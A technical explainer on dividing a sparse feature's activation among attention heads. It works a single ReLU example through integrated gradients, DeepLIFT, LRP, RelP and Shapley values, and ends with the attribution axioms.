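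Lorsa also applies its own threshold. At each token, only the units with the largest values of z write any output (64 units in Pythia-160M), so whether a unit receives any credit depends partly on the other units' values of z.

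## What do path-integral methods give when a threshold follows the sum?

In the running example, DFA's credits of 3, 2 and 1 add up to 6, but the activation is 2. Integrated gradients (IG) divides the activation among the heads by averaging each head's influence over a gradual change from the baseline to the actual input. For a single feature, this multiplies every head's DFA credit by the same factor. The factor depends on how we treat the bias, and several methods with quite different origins use one of the same two factors.

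### Averaging the gradient along a straight line

For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the credit of input i as

(x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α measures how far we have moved from the baseline to the input, and the partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes with x_i at that point.

To apply this to a feature, we take the heads' contributions c₁, ..., cₙ as the inputs and zero as the baseline. Let S be the sum of the contributions and g(S) the resulting activation, with the bias built into g. In the ReLU example, g(S) = ReLU(S − 4). The integral then takes three steps:

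1. At point α, every contribution is α times its actual value, so the sum is αS.
2. A small increase in any contribution raises the sum by the same amount, so the derivative is g′(αS) for every head.
3. The average of g′(αS) over the path is the total rise in the activation divided by the total rise in the sum.

The result is

credit of head h = c_h × (g(S) − g(0)) / S

In the example, the sum rises from 0 to 6 and the activation from 0 to 2, so the factor is 1/3. Heads A, B and C get 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 2. Following the path gives the same answer because the feature stays off until the heads reach two thirds of their strength, and the slope is 1 for the remaining third.

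When an active ReLU feature has a negative bias, g(0) is zero and the factor is the activation divided by S. IG therefore shrinks the DFA credits without changing their order or ratios. If the bias is positive and the feature is active along the whole path, the factor is 1 and the two methods agree.

The third step requires an activation without jumps, so it fails for JumpReLU. ReLU's kink is usually harmless because the path crosses it at a single point. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception. For the function max(x, y), the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so the integral is undefined. A feature would have this problem only if its score were exactly zero all along the path.

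IG descends from the Aumann-Shapley method in economics, which divides the cost of a project among the people whose demands it serves. For example, three customers might together order 3, 2 and 1 units from a supplier that gives away the first four units and charges 1 for each unit after that. Their bill is 2. Under IG, each customer pays the average price of 1/3 per unit. Under DFA, each customer pays the price of the last unit, which is 1, for every unit, so the payments total 6 instead of 2.

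### Other baselines and other paths

The derivation works for any baseline. If the baseline contributions are c′ with sum S′, the credit is

(c_h − c_h′) × (g(S) − g(S′)) / (S − S′)

If the baseline prompt lacks only B's contribution, the sum rises from 4 to 6 and the activation from 0 to 2. The factor is 1, so B gets credit of 2 and the others get none. DFA gives the same result with this baseline.

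The straight line is also a choice, and other paths from baseline to input can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the term "path method" for any method that integrates the gradient along such a path. A path that brings in A and C completely before B gives B the whole activation of 2, because A and C only raise the score from −4 to 0. A path that brings in A completely, then B, then C gives A 0, B 1 and C 1, which also sum to 2.

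This matters in practice because researchers define the path in several ways when they apply IG inside a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares some of them. One, called conductance, moves the model's input in a straight line, and the internal components change in response. Heads can then reach their full outputs at different points along the path, so their credits needn't be proportional to their contributions.

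Another, IG-activations, interpolates a component's own value while the rest of the model runs on the actual input. If we do this for one head at a time, the integral equals the change in the activation when we remove that head. In the example, this gives 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, for a total of 5. Attributions labelled "integrated gradients" may therefore not sum to the activation unless all the heads were interpolated together.

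### Counting the bias as a contributor

So far we have treated the bias as a fixed property of the feature, so it has been −4 at every point on the path. We could instead treat it as another contributor that starts at zero like the heads. At point α, the score is then α(S + b), or α times the actual score. If the actual score is positive, the score is positive everywhere after the start of the path, so the ReLU's slope there is 1. Each contributor's credit then equals its contribution: 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and −4 for the bias, which sum to 2.

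For an active ReLU feature, DFA is integrated gradients (IG) with the bias counted as a contributor. For an inactive feature, the slope is zero all along the path, so IG attributes zero to every contributor, while DFA still divides the score among them.

Each treatment of the bias corresponds to a line joining two points on the graph of the ReLU. If the bias is fixed, the score starts at −4 and ends at its actual value of 2, so the activation rises by 2 while the score rises by 6. If the bias counts as a contributor, the score starts at 0, so the activation rises by 2 while the score rises by 2. In both cases, a head's credit is its contribution times the slope of the line. We call this the proportional rule.

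One objection to counting the bias is that its path goes through features the model doesn't have, since the bias is a learned constant that no prompt removes. Halfway along the path, the heads supply 3 and the threshold has fallen from 4 to 2, so the feature is active. In the real model, the threshold would stay at 4, so halving the heads' outputs to 3 would turn the feature off.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) raise another objection in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, using a single ReLU with a bias of −10. When the input is just above 10, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the input a credit of slightly more than 10 and the bias a credit of −10. When the input is just below 10, both credits are zero. A tiny change in the input causes a large jump in credit, although the output barely changes. The same happens in the running example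 if B's contribution falls from 2 to 0.1, which leaves an activation of 0.1. A's credit is still 3 if we count the bias, but about 0.07 if we hold it fixed. If B's contribution then falls to zero, the feature turns off and A's credit becomes zero either way.

Holding the bias fixed has a disadvantage too, because a head's credit then depends on what else we list as a contributor. Suppose the feature reads the residual stream, its encoder bias is −7, and the token's embedding supplies 3. If we fold the embedding into the bias, the bias is −4 again and A's credit is 1. If we list the embedding as a contributor instead, the sum is 9, the factor is 2/9, and A's credit falls to 2/3, even though the model hasn't changed. With the bias as a contributor, A gets 3 in both cases.

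Every head has the same factor, so it doesn't change how heads rank on one feature. It does affect the results when we add credits across features or prompts, or trace them back through several features. In the example, the fixed-bias credits total 2, the same as the activation, so they remove the gap between total credit and activation that recursive DFA leaves at each step.

### Kobayashi's decomposition of feed-forward layers

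*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) is probably the closest published case to a feature with many heads upstream. It examines how feed-forward layers (MLPs) change the influence of each earlier token. The contributions come from source tokens instead of heads, but the mathematics is the same.

The function in their case is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It equals sΦ(s), where Φ(s) rises from 0 to 1 as the score s increases. For each MLP layer, they proceed as follows:

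1. Split every neuron's score into one term for each source token and one for the biases.
2. Apply IG to each neuron, with all the terms starting at zero.
3. Multiply each token's credits by the layer's output matrix, and use the length of the resulting vector as the token's influence.

The second step gives the bias its own share, so this is the version of IG that counts the bias as a contributor. The tokens' shares and the bias's share together add up to the layer's output, but a map that shows only the tokens leaves out the bias's share.

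Kobayashi and colleagues compute the integral numerically and warn that their analysis would take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. But the formula above makes numerical integration unnecessary for this step. If a token contributes x_j to a score of s, its credit is x_j × GELU(s)/s, which is x_jΦ(s).

This formula also explains how an MLP can change which tokens matter. At any one neuron, the formula multiplies every token's contribution by the same Φ(s), so their order stays the same. The order can change only when we combine neurons. Suppose token X contributes 3 to one neuron and 1 to another, while Y contributes 1 and 3. Their totals are equal before the multiplication, but if the first neuron is nearly off and the second is on, Y's total is larger afterward.

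Kobayashi and colleagues find that such changes are moderate. They compared the ranking of token influences before and after each MLP, using a measure that is zero when the ranking doesn't change. Its average across layers was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. In one GPT-2 example, the MLP in layer 3 strengthened the influence of "rather" on "than". Similarly, switching from DFA to the fixed-bias version of IG can change which head ranks first across many features, though not for a single feature.

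### The same rule under other names

Several methods reduce to the proportional rule at a single feature. The main difference between them is whether they hold the bias fixed.

| Treatment of the bias | Methods | A | B | C | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | IG, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | none |
| Counted | IG, basic LRP, RelP | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, explains the difference between a network's output and its output on a reference input. Its Rescale rule multiplies the credit passing through a nonlinear unit by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its score. With a reference of zero for the heads, the feature's score changes from −4 to 2 and its activation from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1/3. The bias is the same in both cases, so it gets no credit.

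Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the basic rule, in which each neuron passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its score, and the biases absorb a share. In the example, the feature's relevance and score are both 2. Head A supplied 3/2 of the score, so it gets 3/2 of the relevance, which is 3. B and C get 2 and 1, and the bias absorbs −4.

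Other LRP rules separate positive from negative contributions, and one distributes relevance only among the positive ones. In the example, this rule gives 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the same as IG with a fixed bias, but only because every head's contribution is positive. If the contributions were 3, 2 and −1 with a bias of −2, the activation would still be 2, but IG would give 1.5, 1 and −0.5, while the positive-only rule would give 1.2, 0.8 and 0.

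The Rescale rule coincides with basic LRP, and with multiplying the gradient by the input, only if the reference score is zero. Some accounts of these equivalences leave out this condition, which depends on the bias. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) reports that the methods coincide when the activation function passes through the origin and the reference is zero. The running example meets both conditions, with a ReLU and a zero reference for every head, but the bias makes the reference score −4. As a result, the Rescale rule gives A 1, while basic LRP gives it 3.

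*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) carries a decomposition by token through the whole model to its prediction. Kobayashi and colleagues contrast it with their own method and call its treatment of the activation function a "coarse linear approximation". But a line through the origin and the neuron's actual point on the GELU curve has a slope of GELU(s)/s, so it gives exactly the same credits as Kobayashi's integral. At one neuron, the two methods can differ only if DecompX uses a different line or if they treat the bias differently.

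Relevance patching (RelP) applies LRP to research on language models' internals. The standard way to test a component is activation patching, which replaces its output with the one from another prompt and reruns the model. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient, which takes much less compute but is often inaccurate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces that gradient with a coefficient derived from LRP.

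For a GELU, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat Φ(s) as a constant, so each contribution to the score is multiplied by Φ(s). Kobayashi's integral again gives the same result. Arora and colleagues do the same with SiLU, a similar function that equals s times σ(s), where σ(s) is between 0 and 1. For a ReLU, the corresponding step is to treat whether the unit is on as fixed, which gives the DFA credits when the unit is on.

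For smooth functions, freezing gives different credits from using the true slope. If the feature in the example used SiLU, its score of 2 would give an activation of 1.76. Freezing σ(2) at 0.88 gives credits of 2.64, 1.76 and 0.88 for the heads and −3.52 for the bias, which sum to 1.76. The true slope at that point is 1.09, and multiplying the contributions by it would give credits that sum to 2.18.

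### Why the methods diverge when units are stacked

Suppose head A contributes 2 to an earlier feature with a bias of −1, and that feature's activation of 1 adds 1 to the score of a target feature. Head B contributes 2 directly to the target, which also has a bias of −1. The target's score and activation are both 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

With fixed biases, IG divides this equally between the heads. Until halfway along the path, the earlier feature is off and B supplies too little to activate the target. After that, both features are on, so each head gets 1, half of its 2 units.

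The Rescale rule computes a multiplier for each feature separately. The earlier feature's score rises from −1 to 1 and its activation from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The target's score rises from −1 to 2 and its activation from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. Head B gets 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, and head A gets 2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

These credits also sum to 2, but more of the credit goes to B. The target's score rises slowly at first and faster once the earlier feature comes on. IG reflects this because it averages the combined slope along the whole path. The Rescale rule uses only the endpoints of each feature, then multiplies the results.

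Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the difference to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not in general for ratios of finite changes. In the formula they use to illustrate this, the intermediate change cancels and the two sides are equal, so it isn't a counterexample as written. The ratios do multiply correctly in a single chain of units with one input each, but their conclusion is right for networks like the one above, where a unit combines inputs that rise at different rates.

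If we count both biases as contributors, IG and LRP no longer disagree. Scaling the heads and the biases together scales every score by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path. IG, basic LRP and frozen gates all assign 2 to each of A and B and −1 to each of the two biases. The methods agree for any stack of ReLU features with frozen attention and a zero baseline. This agreement doesn't generally hold for GELU or SiLU, because their gates open gradually along the path while RelP freezes them at their final values.

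### Multiplication and the half rule

Many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. One of them, the gate, first passes through a SiLU. Even after we freeze σ, the neuron's activation is still a product, and multiplying gradients by inputs counts a product twice. If the two factors are 3 and 2, the gradient for each factor is the other factor, so each gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6. The credits total 12, although the product is only 6.

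The half rule fixes this by halving the gradient, which gives each factor a credit of 3. Arora and colleagues prove that the credits then sum to the neuron's activation. Without the rule, credit doubles each time a path passes through a gated MLP, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times too much credit.

IG also gives each factor 3 if both start at zero, because each one's average gradient along the path is half the other factor's final value. The half rule is therefore the same as IG for a simple product, but this equivalence depends on freezing σ. If the gate's score is 2 and the other factor is 1, the activation is 1.76 and RelP gives each factor 0.88. IG on the original neuron gives the gate about 0.98 and the other factor 0.78, because the SiLU is curved.

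Attention also multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. Here both versions of RelP freeze the attention weights and give the value vectors all the credit, instead of splitting it equally between the two. DFA and attribution graphs make the same choice and have the same limitation.

RelP's approximations work well for MLPs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how closely its estimates correlated with activation patching results on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons selected using RelP reproduced nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on matching verbs to their subjects. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for IG, and usually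 identified better neurons.

The evidence for attention heads is weaker. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report smaller gains for attention outputs than for MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a benchmark whose components are whole attention heads and MLPs. It measures how much the behaviour of a selected part of the model differs from the full model's, so lower scores are better. RelP averaged 0.08, the same as a method using ordinary gradients, while the best version of IG averaged 0.10.

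## What does the Shapley value give, and what does it cost to compute?

Integrated gradients (IG) introduces all the heads together, a little at a time, whereas the Shapley value introduces them one by one, each in full. The Shapley value credits each head with the change in the activation when it joins, averaged over every possible order because that change depends on which heads are already present. In the running example, A and B get the same credit, although A contributes 3 to the score and B contributes 2. The calculation is trivial for one feature with a dozen heads, but impractical for a whole attribution graph.

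### Heads as players in a game

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group of players earns by working together. A game assigns a worth v(S) to every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players. For a feature, the players are the heads. A coalition's worth is the feature's activation when only the heads in that coalition keep their outputs and all others go to their baselines. The Shapley value of head h is

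credit of head h = Σ_S w(S) × (v(S ∪ {h}) − v(S))

w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where n is the number of heads, |S| is the number of heads in S, and the sum covers every coalition without h. The weight w(S) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the heads in S come before h.

In the ReLU example with a zero baseline, only two of the eight coalitions are worth anything: {A, B} is worth 1 and {A, B, C} is worth 2. Three heads can join in six orders, and each head's change in each order is:

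| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

Every row sums to 2, so the averages do too. Each row is also the result of a path method whose path brings in each head completely before starting on the next.

A and B tie because neither activates the feature without the other. We can also see this by splitting the activation into the parts that each group of heads produces jointly. One unit appears when A and B are both present, so they get half each. The other appears only when all three heads are present, so each gets a third. A and B therefore get 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 each, and C gets 1/3.

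The size of A's contribution still affects the total that the heads share. If A contributed 2.5 instead of 3, the activation would be 1.5, and A and B would get 7/12 each. Half of the drop comes out of B's share, although B's output hasn't changed. A and B get different shares only when A becomes large enough to activate the feature with only C's help. At a contribution of 3.5, A gets about 1.17 and B about 0.92.

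As with IG, the result depends on whether we treat the bias as fixed. If we count it as a fourth player, coalitions without it have no threshold, so A can activate the feature alone. The credits become 25/12 for A, 19/12 for B, 3/4 for C and −29/12 for the bias. They still sum to 2, but A and B no longer get equal credit.

### What an absent head outputs

The formula doesn't specify what a head outputs when it is absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several answers and shows that they lead to very different credits. It uses the name Baseline Shapley for the version above, in which an absent player takes its baseline value. Another version replaces absent players with their expected values given the players that are present. In one of the paper's examples, this version gives a variable x half the credit for the function y², which doesn't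 depend on x. Similarly, if two heads' outputs are correlated, a head that contributes nothing to the score could get credit because its output helps to predict the other's.

A baseline can also come from many prompts. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, argue for calculating credits against each baseline separately and then averaging them, instead of averaging the baselines first. The two methods can give different credits because of the threshold. Suppose a single head contributes 6 to a feature with a bias of −4 on the original prompt, and 0 and 8 on two comparison prompts. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 and 4 on the others, so the head's credits are 2 and −2, which average to 0. If we average the head's outputs first, the baseline contribution is 4, the baseline activation is 0, and the credit is 2.

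### Dividing credit for firing alone

We can also ask only whether the feature fires. A coalition is then worth 1 if its contributions sum to more than 4, and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted vote in which A, B and C cast 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a motion needs more than 4 to pass. In every order of adding the heads, exactly one head takes the total past 4, and a head's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it does so. Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed this measure in 1954 to study power in committees, and political scientists call it the Shapley-Shubik power index.

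The index is 1/2 each for A and B. It is 0 for C because C never affects whether the feature fires. In the ReLU game, C still gets 1/3 because it increases the activation once the feature is on.

The voting comparison assumes that no head contributes negatively to the feature. A head that does can turn the feature off when added to a set of heads, so its index can be negative.

This index can also be very sensitive to the threshold. If the bias were −3.9 instead of −4, A and C could activate the feature together, and the index would change to 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. The ReLU credits would change only slightly, to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.35. This sensitivity is appropriate if we want to know which heads can activate the feature, but a small error in a measured contribution can change the index substantially.

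The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, gives every coalition of the other heads the same weight, regardless of size. Here it also gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for firing, but for the ReLU activation it gives 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1.75 instead of 2. So it violates completeness, the requirement that credits sum to the change in the output. If the credits are rescaled to sum to 2, the credits for two features combined may not equal the sum of their separate credits.

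### Why one feature is cheap

Exact computation requires the worth of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n players. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit at 20 to 25 players. This limit matters most when each coalition requires another run of the network. For a feature that reads a single attention layer, one run provides every head's contribution, and computing a coalition's worth then takes only additions and a ReLU. A layer with 12 heads has 4,096 coalitions, which a laptop can evaluate in a fraction of a second.

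If the feature reads the residual stream, it may receive direct contributions from all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions. Even here, a nearly exact calculation is possible, because the activation depends only on the sum of the contributions. Two coalitions with the same number of heads and the same sum have the same effect on the result, so we can count them together. This technique is called dynamic programming:

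1. Round the contributions to whole multiples of a small step, such as 0.01.
2. Set aside the head whose credit we want. Go through the others one at a time, updating a table of how many coalitions there are of each size and sum.
3. For each entry in the table, calculate how much the activation changes when the chosen head joins. Multiply this by the number of coalitions and their weight, and add up the results.

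For head A, the table has four entries: the empty coalition with a sum of 0, one head with a sum of 1, one head with a sum of 2, and two heads with a sum of 3. Adding A raises the activation by 0, 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum is again 5/6.

With 144 heads and sums that span 1,000 steps, the table has about 144,000 entries, and computing each head's credit takes roughly 20 million additions. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 shifts the sum of 144 contributions by at most 0.72, and usually by much less because the errors partly cancel. The ReLU can't magnify this error. But if we measure only whether the feature fires, rounding can move a coalition's sum across the threshold, so a finer step may be necessary.

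### Sampling and regression

When each coalition requires a run of the model, researchers usually estimate Shapley values rather than compute them exactly. The simplest way is to draw random orders of the heads and average each head's effects across them. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) applies this method to pieces of a model's context and notes that sampling M orders of n players takes roughly M × n evaluations. It also gives an error bound that holds for all players at once.

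The estimated credits always sum to the right total, because the changes in each order do, but individual credits can be noisy. In one random order, A's effect is 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The typical error in A's credit is therefore about 0.09 after 100 orders and 0.009 after 10,000.

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) divides a model's task performance among its heads, using a gate to switch each head on or off. It removes heads in a random order and, to save time, stops measuring their effects once fewer than half remain. This would lose nothing for a feature that needs most of its heads, because the activation is already zero by then. But if a feature depends on one dominant head, stopping early would miss that head's effect in every order that removes it after measurement stops.

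KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses regression. It looks for one number per head such that adding up the numbers for the heads in a coalition predicts the coalition's worth as closely as possible. The fit must match the empty and full coalitions exactly. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) gives the weighting of the other coalitions that makes the answer equal the Shapley value. Each coalition's weight is proportional to

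1 / (C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With three heads, the six remaining coalitions all have equal weight, and the best fit is 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3. With 12 heads, a coalition of one head has 252 times the weight of a coalition of six. If we instead decide by a fair coin flip whether to include each head and fit an ordinary regression, we get the Banzhaf credits. The choice of sampling scheme can therefore change what the regression estimates.

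*OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes newer alternatives, including FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to predict all the Shapley values for an input in one pass. This could help when researchers want to repeat a compute-heavy game on many prompts, but it is unnecessary for a feature with 12 known contributions.

### Passing a random coalition through the ReLU

Ancona and colleagues avoid both listing and sampling coalitions. They consider all coalitions of one size together and approximate the distribution of their sums. For a single feature, the method works as follows:

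1. Choose a head and a coalition size k, from 0 to n − 1.
2. Treat the sum of k randomly chosen other heads as a draw from a bell curve, with a mean and variance calculated from their contributions.
3. Use a known formula for the average value of a bell curve after a ReLU. Calculate this average with and without the chosen head's contribution, and take the difference.
4. Average the differences over all coalition sizes.

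For head A, the score is only really uncertain when exactly one other head is present, because that head may be B or C. B and C contribute 1.5 on average, so the score with A present averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives an average activation of 0.54 instead of the true 0.5, which makes A's final credit about 0.85 instead of 0.83.

This takes about n² evaluations instead of 2ⁿ. Ancona and colleagues tested it on a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs, where exact values required 262,144 evaluations for each case. Their method approximated the Shapley values more accurately than IG and DeepLIFT did, and sampling needed many more evaluations to become more accurate. Because error here means distance from the Shapley value, IG's larger error doesn't make it a worse method for someone who wants proportional credit.

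The bell curve approximates the sums poorly when one head contributes nearly all of the total, as in the "board" feature, because the sums then form two clusters, one with that head and one without it. For a single feature, dynamic programming avoids this problem. The approximation of Ancona and colleagues is more useful in deeper networks, where it passes the mean and variance from layer to layer.

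### Why a whole graph is expensive

In an attribution graph, removing a head can switch off an intermediate feature, which changes the scores of later features. The final activation no longer depends only on one sum of contributions, so we can't use the same table of sums. Each coalition requires another pass through the graph, and a graph that spans many layers and tokens has far more than 12 heads. Treating each head at each token position as a separate player increases the number of players further and can change how much total credit the head gets.

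Calculating Shapley values at each feature and passing the credit backwards would take much less computation, but Ancona and colleagues point out that the chain rule doesn't generally hold for Shapley values. Suppose an intermediate feature activates only if heads D and E are both present. The target has an activation of 1 if that feature is active and head F is present, and 0 otherwise. All three heads are equally necessary, so their true Shapley values are 1/3 each. Working backwards gives half the credit to F and half to the intermediate feature, which D and E split to get 1/4 each.

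DeepSHAP, the method of Chen and colleagues, gains speed by allowing this kind of error. It passes credit backwards with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and averages over many baselines. With a single zero baseline, as Ancona and colleagues note, it is the same as the Rescale rule, so it would give A, B and C credits of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. These match the credits from IG with a fixed bias but are not the Shapley values, so a result labelled "SHAP" doesn't necessarily contain Shapley values.

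### RevealCancel: two groups instead of n heads

DeepLIFT has another rule, RevealCancel, which comes closer to the Shapley value when contributions have different signs. Shrikumar and colleagues put all the positive contributions in one group and all the negative ones in another, and calculate the Shapley value of a game with just these two players. If P and N are the groups' totals, b is the bias and f is the ReLU, the positive group gets

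½ (f(b + P) − f(b)) + ½ (f(b + P + N) − f(b + N))

The negative group gets the rest of the change in the activation. Each member then gets a share of its group's credit in proportion to its contribution. This takes four evaluations of the ReLU, regardless of the number of heads.

Suppose three heads contribute 4, 2 and −3 to a feature with no bias, so its activation is 3.

| Method | Head contributing 4 | Head contributing 2 | Head contributing −3 |
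|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| RevealCancel | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley value | 3.17 | 1.67 | −1.83 |

IG gives the negative head its full −3 because the feature is active along the whole path. The other two methods also include cases where the negative head is added before the positive ones. In those cases, it has little or no effect because the activation can't fall below zero.

RevealCancel doesn't help in the running example. All three contributions are positive, so the rule puts them in a single group and divides the whole activation among them as 1, 2/3 and 1/3. It never separates A and B, so the split can't reflect that each has an effect only when the other is present.

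RevealCancel can also detect that an output depends on both inputs when the network subtracts one from the other. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network that computes the smaller of two inputs, x and y, as x − ReLU(x − y). IG and the Rescale rule give all the credit to the smaller input, while RevealCancel divides it equally between the two.

RevealCancel can also assign credit at a feature that stayed off, by considering the positive contributions to it without the negative ones. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the Rescale rule when scores below the threshold are only noise. On a simulated DNA task, they got cleaner results by using Rescale in the early layers, which detect short patterns, and RevealCancel only in the later, fully connected layer. Sparse autoencoders have thresholds partly to suppress such noise, so the same concern applies to them.

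### What recent work shares out

Recent papers have applied Shapley-style credit to attention heads, but to divide quantities other than a feature's activation. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) studies ten GPT-2 heads on prompts where the model must work out who received an object. It divides the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, with absent heads set to their averages, and evaluates all 1,024 coalitions. The full circuit for this task has 26 heads, which would require evaluating about 67 million coalitions.

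Aghilar and colleagues report a head's smallest effect across coalitions, its effect when it is the only one of the ten present, and how much larger its effect can become with others. Head 10.0 reduces the gap by 0.24 on its own, but increases it by up to 0.78 alongside certain other heads. A Shapley value would average these effects into one number. In the running example, A's effect ranges from 0 to 2, but A gets the same Shapley value as a head that always adds 5/6. Reporting the range as well would distinguish the two without evaluating any more coalitions, since the exact calculation already includes all of them.

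*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) applies the Shapley value inside a single head. The players are the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it carries. They share credit for how far the head's output points towards the correct answer, and an absent player is replaced with its activations from a contrasting prompt. With three players, there are only eight coalitions to evaluate. In heads that copy a name to the output, most of the credit went to the queries, while in heads that suppress the repeated name, most went to the keys. The same calculation could divide a head's contribution to a feature's score. It would include credit for where the head attends, which methods that freeze attention leave out.

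*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) divides joint entropy among heads. This entropy measures how varied the positions that the heads attend to most are across prompts. To avoid evaluating 4,096 subsets per layer, the method keeps only the effects of single heads and pairs. In the running example, the same shortcut would give the three heads 1/2, 1/2 and 0, omitting the unit of activation that needs all three.

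Bouchaffra's formula also adds half of the information that each pair of heads shares. The Shapley value of joint entropy would subtract it, so the published scores increase with redundancy. Removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores still raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to only 33.4, compared with about 38 when heads were removed at random. This supports using the score as a rough guide to pruning, but not treating it as a Shapley value. Because the score doesn't take into account what heads write, it can't identify which head activated a feature.

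Other studies divide the output of a separate model trained on the language model's internals. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) credits heads for the output of a classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, divide a sentiment classifier's output among autoencoder features. Their Shapley values are exact for a linear classifier, where IG gives the same values. For a small neural network, their values are approximate because they use a tool based on DeepSHAP.

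## Which axioms does each method satisfy?

In the running example, DFA credits heads A, B and C with 3, 2 and 1. Integrated gradients (IG) with a fixed bias credits them with 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the Shapley value with 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3. One way to choose between these answers is to check which methods satisfy certain axioms, or properties that any reasonable division of credit should have. Three axioms matter most for a threshold applied to a sum: credits should add up to the activation, they should be proportional to the heads' contributions, and a head's credit shouldn't fall when its contribution rises. DFA, IG and the Shapley value each satisfy a different pair of these axioms, and no method can satisfy all three.

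### Eight axioms

Let c_h be the contribution of head h, c′_h its value at the baseline, F the activation as a function of all the contributions, and φ_h the head's credit. Sundararajan and Najmi define the first seven axioms below, and Ancona and colleagues define the eighth, continuity.

Completeness requires the credits to sum to the change in the activation:

φ₁ + φ₂ + ... + φₙ = F(c) − F(c′)

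In the example, the change is 2. The credits from the Shapley value and from IG with a fixed bias add up to 2, while the credits from DFA add up to 6. If we count the bias as a contributor in IG, the credits add up to 2 only when we include the bias's credit of −4.

Dummy requires φ_h = 0 if the head's output never affects F, for example because the feature's encoder is zero on that head's slice. All the methods satisfy it, since the head's contribution is then zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) states a stricter version, which applies whenever the head's output has no effect on F between its baseline and actual values. If the bias in the example were −7, the heads' total of 6 could not activate the feature, so the stricter version would require zero credit for each head. IG and the Shapley value give zero, but DFA gives 3, 2 and 1.

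Symmetry requires equal credit for heads that play the same role. If swapping c_i and c_j never changes F, and the two heads have equal contributions and equal baselines, then φ_i = φ_j. Any two heads are interchangeable in a sum, so heads with equal contributions must get equal credit, and all the methods satisfy this requirement. This version doesn't apply to A and B, because they contribute 3 and 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also gives the version from game theory: if adding head i to any set of other heads always has the same effect as adding head j, then φ_i = φ_j. A and B meet this condition, because neither activates the feature alone or with only C. The Shapley value must therefore give them equal credit, while IG violates the game-theory version by giving A a credit of 1 and B a credit of 2/3.

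Linearity matters when a later part of the model adds up several features. For any two functions F and G and any numbers α and β,

φ_h(αF + βG) = αφ_h(F) + βφ_h(G)

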